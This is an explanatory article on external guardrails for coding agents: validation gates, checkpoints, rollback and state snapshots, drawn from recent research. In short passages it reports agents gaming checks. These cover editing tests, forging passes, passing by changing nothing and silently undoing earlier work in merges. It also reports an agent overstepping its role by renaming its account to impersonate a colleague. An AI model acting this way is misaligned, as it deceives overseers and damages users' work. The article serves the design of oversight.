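# External guardrails for coding agents: workspace rollback and independent validation

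## What are external guardrails for a coding agent, and where does the idea come from?

An external guardrail for a coding agent is software that checks the agent's work, returns its files to an earlier working state when a check fails, and reports the failure to the agent. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a large language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, sometimes over hundreds of steps with nobody watching. The guardrail is external because the model that did the work does not judge it. The idea dates back to at least 1975, when the computer scientist Brian Randell described programs that test their results and return to a saved state when a test fails.

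### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands, and determines when to check and accept its work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term "agentic harness" for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's context.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command to list the files in a directory. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call,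 such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop then stops, whether or not the file is any good.

The model's only record of the task so far is that growing text, called the agent context, which consists of the instructions, messages and tool results in the model's input at a given step. Bolin points out that each prompt in Codex is an exact prefix of the next, so a tool result from step 3 is still there at step 30, unless the text has grown so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The workspace also persists between steps. It consists of the files, and sometimes the running processes and databases, that the agent can change. An error can remain in the context, the workspace or both.

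### How an early error spreads

Suppose a user asks an agent to add discount codes to a small web shop. The agent opens `prices.py` but reads only the first half. At step 4 it rewrites the whole file and leaves out the tax function, which was near the end of the part it hadn't read. At step 6 the checkout page crashes because it calls the missing function, so the agent edits the page to work without it. At step 9 the invoice module crashes for the same reason, and the agent writes a new tax function there with a guessed rate. By step 15 the program runs, but the invoices are wrong. Every edit after step 4 was a sensible response to what the agent could see. Fixing this now requires undoing changes in three files and recovering a function whose text is no longer in the workspace.

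Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *AgentRewind* that a mistaken step changes both the context and the environment from which all later steps start, and that an agent noticing the mistake can only take more actions, which may not fully reverse it.

Coding agents also tend to make the decisive error before anything looks wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with automatic tests. Working from a language model's draft, two people marked three moments in each run: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; the point after which the run did not recover, whether or not it still could have; and the first observable sign of trouble. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first sign. In some runs,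 the sign did come in time. The models date from 2025, and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the step numbers may not hold for their much stronger successors. Still, if this order of events is at all typical, a check that runs only at the end of a task will often find an error after many further steps have built on it.

### Three jobs, and who holds them

Keeping the lost tax function from ruining the shop requires three jobs: detecting the failure, restoring a state from before it, and informing the agent so that its next attempt differs from the last. Either the agent or its environment can do each job. The environment includes the harness, the test programs and any people involved.

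An agent does its own error detection when it rereads its code and judges it sound, or when it runs tests but chooses which ones to run, when to run them, and how to interpret the output. Detection moves to the environment when a validator does the checking. A validator is any check that runs outside the agent's control and returns a verdict, such as a compiler, a test suite, a script, or a second model. To stop work that fails the check, the harness also needs a gate, a rule that lets work proceed only if the validator passes it. In the web shop example, a gate that ran the invoice tests after every edit would have halted the agent at step 4, provided that somebody had written a test for tax.

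To restore an earlier state, the harness needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of that state. Returning to a checkpoint is called rollback, while continuing from the broken state and fixing it with more edits is called forward repair. A checkpoint that has passed the validator is called a known-good state, although it can still contain defects that no check looks for. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), checkpoints in coding agents usually include project files but leave out running services, installed software and the memory of live processes.

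The agent and its environment often share the job of restoring the workspace. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness copies each file before the model edits it, but the files are restored only when a person presses a key or asks the model to undo. In AgentRewind, a research system built by Zhuang and colleagues, the agent decides when to go back and picks the checkpoint, and the software then restores it.

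Informing the agent means putting something new into its context. AgentRewind has the agent write a summary of the attempt it is abandoning. *CAX-Agent* (2026), a harness for engineering-simulation scripts, sends the simulation program's error log to the model, which proposes a corrected script. The harness enforces a limit on attempts (four in one configuration) that the model does not control.

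Some evidence suggests that doing one job without the others achieves little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the bad state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

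Rollback alone would not have fixed most of these runs either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have run into it again. These figures should be applied to coding agents with some caution, because most of the tasks were question answering, a language model did the annotation, and nobody reran the failures with rollback.

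A fully external guardrail assigns all three jobs to the environment. The validator detects problems, the harness restores the workspace, and the validator's report goes into the agent's context. Most existing tools don't assign all three jobs fully to the environment.

### Recovery blocks

Randell's 1975 paper introduced the recovery block. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) classifies it as backward error recovery, in which the system returns to an earlier state instead of trying to patch the current one. Engineers already knew how to build computers that survived a broken component. Randell aimed instead to cope with mistakes in the design of the software itself, according to the abstract of the paper's reprint, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978).

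*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA on flight-control programs, describes the mechanism in detail. A recovery block contains an acceptance test and several alternates, which are different programs for the same purpose. The system runs the primary alternate and applies the acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program moves on. If it fails, or if the alternate crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system restores the state from just before the block began and runs the next alternate, which might be a simpler routine or an earlier release of the same one. If every alternate fails, the whole block fails, and recovery starts again in the block that encloses it.

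Melliar-Smith's example is a block for sorting numbers. It lists three sorting routines and accepts a result if the numbers are in order and their sum is unchanged. Comparing sums takes less computation than checking that the numbers are the same, but it would miss a faulty routine that turned 1 and 4 into 2 and 3.

The design saves the old value of each variable just before the block first changes it, because copying the entire state at the start of every block would have been far too slow. Claude Code applies the same method to files, copying each one just before editing it.

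The report also estimates how much protection the test provides. Let *f* be the small probability that a piece of code produces an error, and *g* the probability that the acceptance test misses an error. If failures are independent, the chance that a single block returns a wrong result is roughly *g* × *f*, compared with *f* for the same code with no test. For example, if the code produces an error once in 1,000 runs and the test misses one error in ten, about one run in 10,000 returns a wrong result. With two or more alternates, the approximation doesn't depend on how many there are, so improving the test reduces wrong results more than adding a third or fourth alternate.

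The approximation assumes that errors are rare and independent. A coding agent's errors on hard tasks are not rare, and Melliar-Smith regarded independence as the weakest of the assumptions. If the alternates and the acceptance test all rest on the same misunderstanding of the specification, the test will not catch the resulting error.

### Test && commit || revert

The other source of the idea is a working habit for human programmers. In 2018 Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting test-driven development, was teaching at a week-long coding camp in Oslo. He showed the participants how he recorded a small commit (a saved version in Git, the standard version-control program) every time the tests passed, so that he could get back to "a known good state". One participant, Oddmund Strømme, said the rule should be symmetrical, with failing tests triggering a return to the last commit. Beck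 recounts in Increment's *Testing the boundaries of collaboration* (2019) that he hated the idea and tried it because trying it took little effort.

The workflow fits on one command line: `python sample.py && git commit -am "working" || git reset --hard`. The first part runs the tests. The symbol `&&` means "and if that succeeded", so passing tests lead to a commit. The symbol `||` means "otherwise", so failing tests discard every change to tracked files since the last commit. New files that Git does not yet track stay where they are, because a rollback restores only what the checkpoint covers. The test suite detects failures, Git restores the files, and the command is both validator and gate.

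At first, Beck's group retyped the same change and lost it again. Then they began to work in smaller steps, because a small step loses little when it fails. XP123's *TDD, TCR, and Frequent Commits* explains the method's effect the same way, and contrasts it with ordinary test-driven development, where a programmer often fixes a failing test on the spot. *TCR (Test && Commit || Revert)*, a November 2025 entry by the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests evaluating the workflow for building software with generative AI but reports no results.

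### What changes when an agent writes the code

After a failed acceptance test, a recovery block deliberately keeps the details only in a log for engineers. Melliar-Smith writes that "all the evidence is hidden from the alternate" that runs next. This does no harm because the next alternate is a different program, but a coding agent's second attempt comes from the same model as its first. If the harness restored the files and the context exactly and added nothing, the model would get the same prompt that led to the error and could easily make it again.

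Restoring only the files causes the opposite problem, because the context still describes edits that are no longer on disk and includes any false conclusions the agent drew from them. Beck's programmers didn't have this problem, since they saw the code disappear and remembered why. Claude Code's harness partly addresses it by adding a note to the context when a file that the model has read changes on disk. AgentRewind rolls back the context together with the files, then inserts the summary of the failed attempt.

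The agent can also change things outside the workspace, and these changes are called external effects. Recovery blocks had a similar problem. In lecture slides on fault-tolerant design, Johnson asks what happens if the failed module has already affected the equipment it controls. An agent with a terminal and a network connection has far more ways to cause external effects. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would not have changed the account's name back. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote databases, APIs or deployments, and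 the user has to control those with permission rules before the agent acts.

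## What happens in one pass through the loop?

The loop joins the checkpoint, the validator and the report into one routine that the harness runs around the agent. In pseudocode:

```
 1  checkpoint = save(workspace)
 2  report = empty
 3  repeat at most N times:
 4      let the agent work on the task, with report in its context
 5      candidate = clean copy of the work the agent committed
 6      verdict, report = validate(candidate)
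 7      if verdict is "pass":
 8          checkpoint = candidate      # the new known-good state
 9          stop and accept the work
10      restore workspace to checkpoint
11  stop, and hand checkpoint and report to a person
```

N is the retry budget, the maximum number of attempts the harness allows. A long task goes through the loop once for each piece of work, and each pass starts from the last state the validator accepted.

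The save in line 1 has to come before the agent's first edit, because a checkpoint made after an error contains the error. It also helps to run the validator on this starting state. If the invoice test in the web shop was already failing, its failure after the edit is no evidence against the agent. In *The Kitchen Loop*, an account of a system that develops software largely unattended, Roy (2026) classifies a failure as environmental if it also occurs on the code from before a change, and as a regression if the change introduced it.

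In line 4, the agent may break things as long as the damage stays inside the workspace. The harness mainly needs to limit the agent's time. In the experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), an agent revises a program over many sessions, and the framework stops each one at a time limit. The next session starts from the last commit, so unfinished edits are lost.

A state becomes known-good only at line 8. A Git commit isn't enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a commit can preserve insecure code or edits that never passed a test. The same guide recommends comparing the starting and ending revisions. Without that comparison, an agent that changed nothing could pass, because the old code still passes the old tests.

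Line 10 removes the failed attempt so that the next one doesn't build on it. The report must be stored where the restore won't delete it along with the failed work.

### Why the validator gets a clean copy

Running the tests in a copy built only from the committed files and the declared dependencies can catch errors that tests in the workspace miss, though using the workspace would be simpler because the code is already there. Suppose the web shop's agent installs a currency library at step 3 and never adds it to the project's list of dependencies. The tests pass in the workspace because the library is installed there, but the shop crashes as soon as it starts on the live server. The copy would crash during validation, when the agent can still fix the list.

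This kind of omission was common in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested 300 projects written by three leading agents, running each in a clean environment with just the dependencies and instructions the agent had supplied. Only 68.3% ran. A later study of 1,000 projects, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), distinguishes the dependencies the agent declares from those the package manager installs and those the program loads when it runs. A test in the workspace can pass even when the agent's declaration is wrong.

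A check can also damage the work it tests, for example by creating users, filling a database or leaving a server running. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a run in which the agent had to set up a Git server that publishes several branches over HTTPS. After a completion gate, the agent reran the whole workflow on the real server to confirm it worked, and the resulting server failed grading. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) advises running such checks on a copy wherever possible, and rechecking the final result after any check that can change it.

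The agent can write to its own workspace, including any tests stored there. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study by a single operator, considers how an agent might get its task accepted without meeting the checks, by editing the tests, forging a pass, or presenting results from a different version of the code. The operator therefore runs verification on a separate trusted machine, which issues a signed receipt recording the starting commit and fingerprints of the exact files and environment. The signing key is outside the agent's sandbox.

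*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) puts the agent and the verifier in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and software. Only the project's Git directory passes from one to the other. The verifier adds tests that the agent never had access to, runs the code under an account with few privileges, and collects the results in memory because the tested code could overwrite a results file.

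A clean copy can leave out something the tests need. In one of Roy's deployments, the demonstration tests ran for twenty iterations without access to an outside data service because the clean copies lacked its key. The fix was to add the settings file to each clean copy and check for the key before testing. The harness needs an explicit list of what may be carried over into the copy, and the agent should not be able to edit that list.

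### Program-Agent, a full example

In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe a harness called Program-Agent that implements nearly every line of the pseudocode on top of Claude Code. They tested it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code or network connection, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent delivers source code and a script, `compile.sh`, that builds an executable from it.

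Program-Agent divides the work among separate model sessions. An analysis session reads the documentation, experiments with the original program, and writes down how it behaves. An implementation session writes the code from those notes. A review session then runs the original and the new program side by side and lists the differences for the next implementation session to fix. Each session starts with an empty context and receives only earlier sessions' written reports, which it cannot alter. A budget of K rounds allows one analysis, K implementations and K − 1 reviews. No review follows the last implementation, because no later session would use it.

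The implementation session cannot run the original program. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent with access might keep probing rare edge cases after finishing its main job and so delay delivery.

The reviewer works on a disposable copy of the source code and a read-only copy of the new executable. File permissions protect the executable and the earlier reports. The reviewer is told not to edit the source code, but no permissions enforce this. Any edits would still never reach the real workspace, because the orchestrator (the program that runs the sessions) deletes the reviewer's copy afterwards.

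The gate runs after each implementation session. The orchestrator checks that the agent has written a delivery report, that no tracked file has uncommitted changes, and that `compile.sh` is in Git. It records the current commit and exports it as a clean archive into a new directory. In that directory, it removes the settings that point to network proxies and package registries, then runs `compile.sh` with a 300-second limit. The round passes if the script succeeds and produces a file named `executable`.

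Suppose the agent writes a new file, `parser.c`, but doesn't commit it. The program compiles in the workspace. The check for uncommitted changes misses the file because it covers only files that Git already tracks. But the archive doesn't contain `parser.c`, so the build from the archive fails.

The orchestrator then deletes the failed build, resets the workspace to the commit it captured at the start of the round, and removes new untracked files except reusable Go caches. The `git reset --hard` in Kent Beck's workflow would have left `parser.c` in place. A fresh session then restarts the round. It receives a bounded diagnostic (a length-limited description of what went wrong) but not the transcript of the failed attempt. The default is two attempts, and the maximum is three. The rollback is wasteful in this example because the new session has to rewrite a file that only needed committing.

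Every revision that builds becomes the "last-stable" state, which consists of a source commit and the executable built from it. The orchestrator restores both at the end of the run, or after a later error or timeout. If no round produced a working build, the orchestrator deletes any leftover executable so that nobody can grade an unchecked one.

The archive is less isolated than BOBA's separate containers. The build directory appears to be in the same container as the workspace, so the build would exclude uncommitted files but could still use software the agent installed elsewhere in the container.

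The gate is also weak, because a program can compile and still behave wrongly. If round 3 produced a good program and round 4 broke half its commands but the code still compiled, round 4 would become the last-stable state. The reviewer would probably notice and round 5 might fix it, but a review cannot block or reverse a promotion. If the damage came in the final round, Program-Agent would deliver the broken program. The listed conditions also don't require a new commit, so from the second round on, an agent could pass by writing a delivery report and changing no code.

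### What the ProgramBench results measure

Yang and colleagues compared five rounds of Program-Agent with a single session of ordinary Claude Code running the same model. The scores are the average share of behavioral tests that the finished programs passed.

| Model | Claude Code alone | Program-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.87% | 55.71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned on similar tasks | 42.84% | 56.25% |
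| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.68% | 58.97% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, improved greatly with Program-Agent, which used fewer output tokens than Claude Code alone. The share of tasks on which the new program passed at least three quarters of its tests rose from 18% to 34%, but the share on which it passed every test stayed at 0.5%, or one task in 200. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started much higher, gained little.

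These figures measure the whole workflow: the separate sessions, notes, reviews, extra rounds, compilation check and rollback. Yang and colleagues report no ablation of revision management, which would switch off only the build check and rollback. They also don't report how often builds failed or rollbacks occurred.

In their comparison of different budgets, the fine-tuned model passed 43.49% of tests with one round, while Claude Code alone passed 42.84%. That round included the analysis, the clean build and a retry after rollback, but no review, and together these added less than one percentage point. The score rose to 54.13% with three rounds and 56.25% with five. Later rounds add reviews and working time and give rollback more accepted work to protect, so the comparison cannot separate these effects. The reviews seem the most likely cause of the improvement, because they are the only new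 source of information about how the program should behave.

### Autoresearch: an external rule that the agent enforces

Program-Agent accepts any version that compiles, even if it is worse than the one before. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model and keeps a change only if it improves a fixed metric. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same design, with a frozen evaluation file, an editable training file, and a natural-language program that directs the agent.

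Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes. The metric is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training:

bits per byte = total cross-entropy in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the text, so lower is better. According to the software company Verdent, counting bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. The evaluation function is in `prepare.py`, which is off limits to the agent. Karpathy's progress chart, which Garry's List reproduces, shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran the system overnight and got 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain.

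The rule for keeping a change is therefore external to the agent, which cannot choose the metric or the threshold, but the agent enforces the rule itself by following English instructions that Karpathy wrote in a file called `program.md`. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which adapts the loop to medical AI, prints its version of the file. In that version, the agent commits a change, runs the training, extracts the metric from the log, and records it. If the result is worse, the instruction is "you git reset back to where you started". If the agent misread the log or skipped the reset, the worse version would stay and the next experiment would build on it. The five-minute limit is stricter because the code also enforces it, according to a reader's notes on the project, *karpathy/autoresearch*.

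The adapted file also has an instruction for the agent to keep its results table out of Git, so the record of failed ideas survives each reset.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* divides the jobs the other way round. Its framework resets the workspace at the start of every session, whatever the agent does, but the agent decides what to commit after testing its change with a scorer the framework provides. If the agent commits a worse program, the reset preserves it. In a fully external loop, the harness must control both the decision to promote a state and the command that restores one.

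Requiring an improvement protects against the kind of decline that Program-Agent allows, at least in what the metric measures. It also rules out changes that worsen the score now but would allow a larger gain later, such as reorganizing the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to its single, unambiguous metric. Most programming tasks have no such metric, and where one exists, the agent may learn to improve the score without doing better work.

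### When the loop stops

Karpathy instructs the agent never to stop, and the loop runs until a person interrupts it. That is reasonable for an open-ended search on one machine, where each failed experiment takes five minutes. An agent with a specific task needs a limit, because it may never succeed.

Harnesses usually set several nested limits. Program-Agent allows 300 seconds for a build, two attempts at a stage, five rounds of implementation, and eight hours for the whole task. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a coding agent gets at most 20 steps to fix an issue in an isolated copy, and a separate reviewer receives the result only if the tests pass.

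A simple calculation shows what a retry budget buys. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, and *g* the chance that the validator accepts a faulty one. If the validator never rejects correct work and attempts are independent, the chance that all N attempts fail the check is ((1 − *p*)(1 − *g*))^N. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.1:

| Attempts allowed | Correct work accepted | Faulty work accepted | Handed to a person |
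|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 8.3% | 9.1% |

Retries reduce the number of tasks a person has to handle, but one in eleven accepted results is faulty, however many retries are allowed. Real retries do worse because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the tasks left after several attempts are mostly the hard ones. Work accepted on a late attempt is therefore more likely to be faulty.

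A retry budget covers only one piece of work. Roy's Kitchen Loop finds its own work, so it also needs rules for stopping the whole system. One agent acts as a user of the product and files a ticket for whatever breaks. Other agents write fixes and merge them after automated review. Each iteration ends with a "regression oracle", a repeatable test of whether the product works at least as well as before. Roy ran the system on two financial software products for about seven weeks, and it merged more than 1,094 pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

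Five pause gates decide whether it continues. The numbers are the default settings.

| Gate | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Regression failure | The oracle's pass rate is too low three times in a row | Pause the loop |
| Canary escape | The quality checks accept an obviously bad input planted to test them | Warn the operator |
| Drift | A quality metric declines for three iterations in a row | Warn the operator |
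| Backpressure | More than 10 pull requests are open | Only finish existing work until fewer than 5 are open |
| Starvation | Ten iterations in a row produce no new code | Only monitor, and alert a person |

Two of these gates only issue a warning, so the loop continues unless somebody reads it. None of the gates restores an earlier state. The oracle runs after changes are merged, and a failing result can pause the system but doesn't undo the change that caused the failure.

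The starvation gate fired 11 times between iterations 112 and 127 on one product, when all the remaining work required changes to a separate codebase that the loop couldn't edit. Once those changes were made, the loop resumed and produced 14 pull requests in one batch. The system stores its counters on disk so a restart can't reset them and let a stuck loop keep running.

Handing work to a person can cause a stall. By default, a pull request that fails once in the merging phase gets a "needs-attention" label, and the system then skips it. These labels originally never expired, and they once blocked all merging for 62 hours. They now expire. The person who takes over the work needs a record of what happened, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists what to keep: the task, the workspace or branch, the starting revision, the commands run, the test results, and the final revision if there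 is one.

According to Roy, people intervened most often because a model had resolved a merge conflict (two changes to the same code) by silently undoing earlier work. Someone had to notice the bad merge and revert it. Roy also reports zero regressions, but counts only those the oracle detected. The oracle evidently missed at least some of the damage from bad merges, and a pause gate that depends on the oracle cannot stop the loop for failures it misses.

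## What must be saved so that a rollback restores a working state?

A program needs more than its source code to run, so a checkpoint of the source code alone may not be enough. Suppose that during a failed attempt, the agent upgrades a library, renames a database column and leaves an old server running. The web shop could still crash after the harness restores every source file.

### Layers of state

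An agent can change at least five layers of its workspace:

| Layer | Example in the web shop | What can happen if a rollback misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked files | `prices.py` | The faulty code stays |
| Untracked and ignored files | A new test file; the `.env` file that holds passwords | An abandoned test keeps failing, or a changed setting stays changed |
| Installed packages | A newer version of the currency library | The old code calls a function that the new version lacks |
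| Local databases | `shop.db`, in which the agent renamed a column | The old code looks for the old name |
| Running processes | A server that the agent started for testing | The server keeps running the discarded code |

Git tracks a file once somebody adds it to the repository. A project's `.gitignore` file lists what Git should skip, usually passwords, downloaded packages, build output and local databases. Git therefore doesn't track much of what a program needs to run.

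DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving and restoring terminal sessions, also covers the shell's own context and activated environments, which determine which installed packages a command uses. No local checkpoint covers the state held in remote services.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the layers matter. For each of three agents, they recorded its actions on 100 tasks it could solve. They then replayed each recording, crashed the sandbox (the isolated environment where the commands run) once at a random point, restored some of the state, and continued. The table shows how many tasks still ended correctly.

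| What they restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes in existing projects, and the benchmark grades the changed source code, so saving the files was enough for a rollback. Terminal-Bench grades the state of the whole sandbox, and its tasks often depend on a program that keeps running in the background.

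In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, with conversation and files restored, 48% of replays succeeded but only 34% of runs with a live model did. Unlike a replay, a live agent could notice that a server is missing and restart it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed the missing state, tried to repair it, and moved further from the original run. A stronger model might repair it better.

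### When files and processes disagree

A crash stops every process. A rollback of files leaves them all running, which can be more confusing.

Suppose the web shop's agent starts a server in the background to view the pages. At step 4 it deletes the tax function from `prices.py` by mistake, then restarts the server, which loads the faulty file into memory. The validator rejects the work and the harness restores `prices.py`, but the server keeps running the faulty version because, like many servers, it reads its code only at startup. On its next attempt the agent opens the checkout page and gets the same crash. It opens `prices.py`, finds the tax function where it should be, and starts searching the files for a bug that is no longer in them.

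The validator avoids this mistake if it starts its own server from a clean copy, but the agent may now change correct code until the old server stops returning errors.

The opposite mismatch, restoring a process without its files, is just as bad. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that the process then works on data that has changed since the process last read it.

One remedy is to stop every process during a rollback and start the necessary ones again. *TenonAgent* (2026) goes further and requires that no process outlive the action that started it. Each command runs in a fresh process, all lasting changes go into designated directories, and the system can rebuild everything else from a base image. A checkpoint then only has to save files. If the agent starts a server that later steps depend on, these conditions no longer hold, so the controller keeps the sandbox running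 instead of tearing it down.

Stopping a process can be difficult. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent was setting up QEMU, a program that emulates a computer. An old QEMU process kept its network port occupied for about three minutes despite repeated attempts to kill it. They estimate that restoring the whole sandbox would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds. They calculated this by replacing the cleanup steps with a measured restore time, without rerunning the agent.

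### What each technique saves

A Git commit saves only tracked files. After a failure, the harness can keep untracked and ignored files or delete them with `git clean`, but it can't restore their earlier contents. Deleting the ignored files would remove the shop's passwords, and Git has no copy of them.

A Git worktree is a second working directory attached to the same repository. The harness can give each attempt its own worktree and delete the directory if the attempt fails. A new worktree starts without the ignored files, so the harness has to supply the passwords and packages again.

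A plain copy of the project directory includes ignored files and any database stored there. It misses packages installed elsewhere, and larger directories take longer to copy. If a database is running during the copy, the result may mix data from before and after a write.

Copy-on-write filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, avoid most of the copying. A snapshot preserves the current blocks of data, and the filesystem writes later changes to new blocks. ZFS snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds in Wu and colleagues' tests. A snapshot covers everything on its filesystem, which can include the packages and the database.

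A container image, made with a command such as `docker commit`, saves the container's own files, including software installed anywhere inside it. It leaves out directories that the container shares with the host machine, which often hold the project or the database. It also doesn't save running processes, so they have to be restarted after a rollback.

To save a running process, a harness can use CRIU, a Linux tool that writes the process's memory, open files and connections to disk. How long this takes depends on how much memory the process uses and how many sandboxes share the machine. Wu and colleagues found that 16 simultaneous saves of 128 MB took 1.3 seconds, while 64 simultaneous saves of 1 GB took 47 seconds.

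A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory of an entire emulated computer, including every process, but it may not save the disk. For example, Firecracker, a widely used virtual-machine program, leaves the disk for the harness to save separately.

Dong and colleagues compare the time each approach takes:

| Approach | Files | Processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s |
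| Directory copy | Yes | No | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s |
| Docker commit and restart | Yes | No | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Yes | No | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

The last three rows are averages from tests by Dong and colleagues, who built DeltaBox. CubeSandbox and E2B are sandbox products that save whole virtual machines. A "yes" under files means only that the approach can save some files, since a Git worktree and a Btrfs snapshot cover very different parts of the disk.

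### How DeltaBox saves files and memory together

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analyzed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory.

DeltaBox stores files in a layered filesystem, which the agent sees as one ordinary directory tree. Only the top layer is writable. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the layers that made up the earlier state and again adds an empty one on top. The switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

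DeltaBox saves the agent's memory by forking its worker process, which creates a duplicate that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something. The duplicate stays frozen as a template. A rollback kills the current worker and forks a new one from the template. In the background, CRIU also writes a copy to disk in case DeltaBox has to discard the template to free memory. Restoring from that copy took 9.29 milliseconds on average.

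The saved worker and its saved files must come from the same moment. DeltaBox saves both while the worker is waiting between commands, and a checkpoint becomes available only once both are saved. During a rollback, the restored worker receives no command until its files are restored too.

The agent also spends much of its time waiting for the language model, and DeltaBox saves state during those waits. Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded searches, in which an agent explores many possible fixes and keeps returning to earlier states. DeltaBox added 1–2% to the combined time of the model and the actions, compared with 64–86% for E2B and 74–104% for CubeSandbox.

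Those searches averaged about 28 restores in 30 iterations, far more than a guardrail would usually need, because a guardrail restores only after a failed check. A half-second restore, as in E2B, would usually be fast enough for a guardrail. Low overhead when saving matters more, because the harness has to save whether or not anything later goes wrong.

DeltaBox's checkpoints also cover less than the table suggests. They include only the files in the repository that DeltaBox manages, so a package installed elsewhere in the virtual machine would remain after a rollback. The fast restore works only if the worker has no other threads or child processes at the time of the checkpoint. If the web shop's server were running as a child process, DeltaBox would have to use the slower copy on disk.

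*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) similarly pairs process and file state, using existing tools. It freezes every process in the container, saves the processes with CRIU and the whole container filesystem with ZFS, and then unfreezes the processes. On a rollback, it stops the container, restores the files, and restarts the processes last, so that no process runs against the wrong files. In replays, saving after every tool call and rolling back at the end added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 build and configuration tasks. Full snapshots with the container program's own command added 20% and 59%, respectively.

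### What Claude Code's checkpoints cover

Claude Code's checkpoints are much simpler and cover only files. According to Anthropic's *Checkpointing*, Claude Code creates one whenever the user sends a prompt that starts a turn. The `/rewind` command then lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both.

Coverage depends mostly on whether Claude has changed a file with its own editing tools:

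| Change | Does rewinding undo it? |
|---|---|
| Claude edits `prices.py` with an editing tool | Yes |
| A shell command later changes `prices.py` | Yes |
| A shell command changes `cart.py`, which Claude has not edited | No |
| A shell command installs a package or alters `shop.db` | No |
| A subagent (a helper session) edits a file that Claude had already edited | Yes |
| A subagent edits any other file | Usually no |

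The gap for shell commands is serious because agents use them often; they made up 60% of all tool calls in Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings. Anthropic recommends Git for the files that rewinding misses, but Git would not restore a database excluded from version control.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. It creates only one checkpoint per prompt. If the user types "add discount codes" and the agent works for 15 steps, the only checkpoint for that work is from before step 1, so rewinding would remove the good changes along with the bad.

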